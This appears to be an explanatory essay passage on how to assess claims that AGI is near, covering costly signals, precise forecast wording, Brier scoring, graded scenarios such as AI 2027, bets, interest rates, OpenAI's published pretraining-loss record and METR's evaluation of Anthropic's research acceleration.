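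Altman's remarks about the share price are a much weaker signal than such spending. In *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, Dina (2026) reports that he told *Vanity Fair* that OpenAI would put its mission first, and that if the share price dropped, "then it falls". OpenAI was still only considering a public share sale, so he had no public price to sacrifice. He also has no equity in the company, which removes one motive for hype but means he would lose less from a fall than most chief executives would.

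### What a sacrifice can't prove

A costly act shows that someone believes a claim, but sincere people are often wrong. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that the world would end on 21 May 2011. Kokotajlo risked most of what his family owned, and he has since moved his forecasts both later and earlier. A resignation does not measure AI, unlike the figures OpenAI published in November on how well its models predict text.

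Most of these acts also concern the dangers of AI instead of when AGI will arrive. A bet can test belief in a date directly, even if the bettor expects to be dead by then, as long as they are paid upfront. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. The stake is too small to prove much, but the same bet for a year's salary would be informative.

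The people who resign publicly are also a biased sample. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting because raising it felt risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. The concerns included accuracy and capability as well as safety, so some may have been fairly mundane. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the end of September, for what it called mishandling sensitive information, is unlikely to have made speaking up feel safer.

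Employees who are unimpressed by AI also go unheard. Nearly a quarter of the workers in the same survey said that their company overstates what its AI can do. An employee who quits because AGI seems far away has no emergency to announce and would be unlikely to reach 150 million people. Suppose 3% of frightened employees would resign in public, and only 0.3% of the others would pretend to be frightened and do the same. A listener who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a particular employee was frightened should raise that to 91% after the employee resigns in public. But the listener still wouldn't know how many frightened or unimpressed colleagues stayed in their jobs.

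Signals can also lose their value as evidence. In the example of the delayed model, the delay showed that the company was frightened because it lost $500 million in sales to gain a reputation for care worth only $300 million. If the public comes to admire such delays so much that the reputation is worth $600 million, a company that isn't frightened would also profit from delaying, and a delay would no longer show fear. Resignations could also become weaker evidence as departing researchers find audiences, jobs and donors waiting for them. Some commenters on Robinson's essay already complained that a post like his appears every two weeks, with the author praising their colleagues and mentioning that their stock options have vested, though Coxon's had not.

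## Claims that outsiders can check

Even a sincere warning can be wrong, so listeners need a claim that somebody else can test. Most claims that AGI is near can't be tested until it is too late to act on the result.

### Rewriting "AGI is a few years away"

A claim that AGI is near is hard for outsiders to check if it gives no specific date and doesn't define AGI. Suppose a chief executive announces that AGI is a few years away. If it doesn't seem to have arrived by 2031, the executive can say that "a few" meant eight, or that AGI came in 2029 and the critics failed to recognise it.

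AGI could be defined as "AI that does almost any job people do at a computer as well as a typical professional". This makes clear that AGI need not include robots, but people could still argue about whether a particular system qualified. A test would settle most of those arguments. An independent panel could collect finished work from 100 occupations, keep it secret, and give AI systems the same instructions the professionals had. Reviewers would then compare the AI's work with the professionals' without knowing which was which. By this test, AGI would have arrived when reviewers preferred the AI's work at least half the time in at least 90 of the occupations.

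The executive still has to say when, and how likely it is. Suppose the answers are the end of 2029 and 40%. A listener can now see that this is about ten times the 4% that Laplace's rule gives for the same period, and can ask what justifies the difference. The last thing to add is what would count against the claim before the deadline. The whole statement might then read:

> There is a 40% chance that by 31 December 2029 an AI system will match typical professionals in at least 90 of 100 computer-based occupations, on work that an independent panel has kept secret. If no system has matched them in 50 occupations by the end of 2027, I will lower that estimate to 10%.

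Few chief executives would talk like this, and headline writers would probably shorten it to "AGI by 2029" anyway. But an interviewer could ask for any of the missing parts in one question, and listeners would learn something from a refusal to answer.

Sarma and colleagues give a good reason for the secrecy. Companies compare models using standard tests called benchmarks, but within two years of a leading benchmark's release, the best models often score too close to the maximum for the test to show which is better. Test questions also leak into the text that models train on. A forecast that AI will pass a public benchmark can therefore come true even if AI still lacks the ability the test's makers meant to measure.

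Their review identifies other gaps that no single speaker could fill. Outsiders can't continuously track what AI can do because they mostly see new models when companies release them. Forecasts based on computing power shape many people's expectations but have had little independent checking. Researchers asked about the same kind of AGI can give dates ten to fifteen years apart depending on how the question is worded.

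### Scoring a forecast

A probability also lets anyone score the forecaster afterwards. The usual method is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so a lower score is better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 70% scores 0.49 and one who gave it 10% scores 0.01. If it does happen, the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.81.

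The Brier score, where lower is better, gives people a reason to state the probability they really believe. Someone who privately thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so. Saying 90% to get attention would raise the expected score to 0.57, and saying 0% to look cautious would raise it to 0.30.

AGI will arrive once at most, so nobody can build a good track record by forecasting it. If it comes in 2029, a person who gave it a 10% chance may have judged badly, or may have judged well and seen something unlikely happen. One result can't show which, though fifty results can come close to showing it. If forecasters each give 70% to fifty unrelated events, a good one would see about 35 happen, and an overconfident one whose events really had even odds would see about 25. A listener who trusts everyone with at least 30 successes would still wrongly trust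 about one in ten of these overconfident forecasters and wrongly reject about one in twenty good ones.

A speaker who wants people to believe a claim about AGI has to build a record on smaller, earlier predictions. These help only where people who expect AGI soon and people who expect it later disagree about them. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the two groups did about equally well because they had made similar predictions for the year.

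### Forecasters with a record

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them the following year. It counts 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Most commentators don't publish their misses. But the 48% graded right is hard to interpret, because that rate would be excellent for predictions that everyone else thought far-fetched and poor for safe bets.

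Forecasting sites such as Metaculus avoid this problem by collecting probabilities on questions with written rules for deciding the answer, and by scoring every forecaster. But those rules may not match what readers have in mind. Metaculus's best-known question about AGI requires, among other things, a system that can direct a robot to assemble a model car. AI could take over most office work while that question stayed open, and the site's median date of 2033 partly reflects when forecasters expect AI to manage the robot task.

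The AI 2027 scenario is the best example of a graded forecast that concerns AGI directly. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 and graded its predictions for that year in early 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so a year of the scenario took about eighteen months.

That figure depends on the method of averaging. The version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong gives 58% to 66% when the graders average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, closer to Todd's estimate, though the graders consider this a worse indicator. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.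 The graders expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, before accounting for any help from AI itself.

The hardest thing to grade was how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project explained that its estimate of the speedup in late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. The graders had since decided that the original estimate was too high, so a real rise over the year counted as almost no progress. But according to a reply published by Second Thoughts, AI companies' revenue was running ahead of the scenario.

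The people who grade AI 2027 also wrote it, although the low mark they gave themselves suggests that they weren't being generous. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* describes an effort by someone unconnected with them. Each prediction has a page that lists the evidence for and against it and what would change the verdict.

By November 2026, how accurate the scenario looked depended on which part one checked. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), put AI's acceleration of research several months ahead of the scenario. His comparison covered one quantity as of October 2026, while the official grading covered many quantities but only through the end of 2025. Because admirers and critics can each pick the predictions that support their view from a long scenario, it helps to fix the list of predictions and the grading date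 in advance.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in a 2024 series of essays. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks him wrong for expecting American companies to keep a lasting lead over open models, since the best Chinese ones were three to six months behind. It leaves his AGI prediction open. Because he had defined AGI as AI that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, the grader could identify what was missing, which was AI doing research from start to finish by itself.

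### Bets and interest rates

A bet requires both sides to agree on terms, which matter as much as the stake. Caplan's $100 bet with Yudkowsky, for instance, is in effect a loan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5% annual interest above inflation, which he doesn't have to repay if the world ends. Someone with credit card debt would have reason to accept those terms even without fearing AI.

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI's policy team. They listed ten tasks, including writing books good enough for a Pulitzer prize and turning published mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. Those stakes favor Brundage only if AI has more than about a 91% chance of succeeding. He may have accepted bad odds to make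 a point, but the outcome will still show who was right.

Financial markets hold far larger bets, and some economists think they show that investors don't expect AGI soon. Their argument uses the real interest rate, which is what lenders earn after inflation. In a standard model of saving,

r = ρ + θ × g

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer money now to money later, *g* is how fast they expect their spending to grow, and θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and people expect growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If they expected AGI to raise growth to 20%, they would see little point in saving for a future in which they would be rich anyway, and lenders would have to offer 21%. Expecting a catastrophe has the same effect. A 10% chance each year that AI kills everyone would add about ten points, because nobody needs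 savings for years they won't see.

Expecting AGI soon should raise real interest rates, whether people hope for it or fear it. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish pointed out that long-term real rates in the United States were below 2%, and concluded that investors did not expect AGI for decades. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US bond yields tended to fall around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, the opposite of what one would expect if each release convinced investors that AGI was closer.

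Critics doubt that interest rates reveal so much about expectations of AGI. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. Heavy borrowing by governments or for data centres pushes rates up regardless of beliefs about AGI. An investor who is sure that AGI is coming could bet against thirty-year bonds, but might lose money for years before other investors agreed, and could collect nothing if AGI caused a catastrophe.

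If investors have learned from failed forecasts to discount talk of AGI, low interest rates reflect only that skepticism. They are not independent evidence that the skepticism is justified.

### OpenAI's loss record

Companies can also let outsiders check their claims by publishing measurements. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well the company's models predict text. He wrote that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. That disadvantage to the company makes the record somewhat more credible.

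Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower loss means better prediction. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average negative logarithm of such probabilities for every word, or piece of a word, in a long text. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the right next piece of text a probability of about 37%, and the mathematics model about 47%.

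Two days after Pachocki's post, the evaluator METR published its analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The data cover 13 models, which OpenAI tested on the same sample of its own code, held back from training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Cotra and Denain left an unreleased model out of the fit.

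The sevenfold figure may partly reflect OpenAI catching up after delays, as gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, some of the progress in the steep line was delayed from the period of the shallow line. The figure could also mean that AI is speeding up its own development. If the loss keeps falling by 0.15 a year through 2027, the delayed work can't be the full explanation. If the loss flattens, the catching-up explanation becomes much more plausible.

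On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI, which is how Pachocki wanted companies to use it. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), one drawback is that a company can change its loss by changing how it trains a model or formats the test. Another is that loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they practise tasks and get feedback. The article compares some OpenAI models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

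| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of these models at predicting text but came third in ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The loss record therefore reflects almost none of the improvement in between. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured this effect in models that anyone can download. Among those with the same loss, capability rose about 52% as fast as among the best downloadable models, with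 a margin of error from 35% to 75%.

Kaplan's objection about gaming is strongest if governments or companies adopt a limit. A company under a limit would want its loss to look high, while a company raising money would want it to look low. The figure is probably most reliable when nothing depends on it. OpenAI published its record before any limit existed, but while it was considering a share sale.

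Outsiders can check METR's arithmetic and compare the curve with public benchmarks, but they can't rerun the test because the code is private. OpenAI admits that the sample is small. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how steeply its curve and OpenAI's fall, but not their loss values.

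It is also unknown what loss would amount to AGI. Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki does make one such prediction, that "further transformative capabilities" will appear between about 0.70 and 0.68. At this year's rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to that range in roughly five or six months. OpenAI, at least, can check the loss, but almost any impressive new product could count as transformative.

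### What evaluators can confirm

An evaluator with access to a company can examine more than its published numbers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about fifteen staff interviews, examined internal data on benchmarks and computing, and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

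The estimate is sensitive to choices that readers of the headline wouldn't see. METR's main calculation from benchmark scores gave 1.9, but reasonable alternatives gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR caught something that outsiders couldn't have. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97.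 Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it understated how close the company thought it was. A company that hypes its progress at every chance would be expected to overstate it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

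But readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping its competitors, a reasonable motive but also a convenient one. METR was allowed to say that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know how much they are missing. Even the people who saw all the evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it.

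Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* would make it somewhat easier for outsiders to check claims about AI progress. The company published figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. Having several evaluators would be better than having one because a company could less easily dismiss them all, but they would still need its permission to be there.

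Evaluators can confirm that a company has the numbers it cites, that its public summary matches its private one, and that its staff say the same things in interviews as its executives say in public. They can't confirm a forecast. For example, METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving up to October 2026, but whether that pace continues depends on obstacles that nobody has met yet.

### A checklist

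A listener who hears that AGI is near could ask:

1. What exactly would have to happen, and who would decide that it had?
2. By what date?
3. How likely does the speaker think it is?
4. What should we see before then if the speaker is right, and what would change the speaker's mind?
5. Can anyone outside the company check the evidence?
6. How have the speaker's earlier forecasts turned out?

In a November 2026 post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolated the trend in Anthropic's internal research data. He wrote that on this trend Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that research there would "plausibly" be close to fully automated by the end of that year. That would be AGI, or very nearly, by Aschenbrenner's definition, but not by a definition that includes physical work such as plumbing.

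Todd's claim is fairly specific about the event and very specific about the dates. "Leading" research is a loose term, but outsiders could measure it with Anthropic's published figures on how much of its research AI does. The mid-2027 date also provides an early test of the later one. If people are still directing most of Anthropic's research next July, full automation by December will look much less likely.

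Todd gives no probability, and "plausibly" could mean 20% or 70%. If research isn't automated by the end of 2027, critics will say he was wrong, he can reply that he only called it plausible, and nobody will be able to calculate a Brier score for his forecast. He also doesn't say what would change his mind. His evidence comes from Anthropic, so outsiders depend on the company's figures until the promised evaluators arrive. But Todd doesn't work there, and anybody can redo his extrapolation from whatever data the company has published.

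His record is mixed, and one of his misses was unusual because he underestimated AI. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous mathematics problem by the end of 2027. AI has since solved one, so he scores 0.86 on that question, close to the worst possible. One score can't show that he is generally too cautious, but he plainly doesn't always predict a breakthrough next year.

Todd's post is a good reason to look at Anthropic's figures again in July and to ask him for a number in the meantime, but a listener shouldn't treat it as a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2027.
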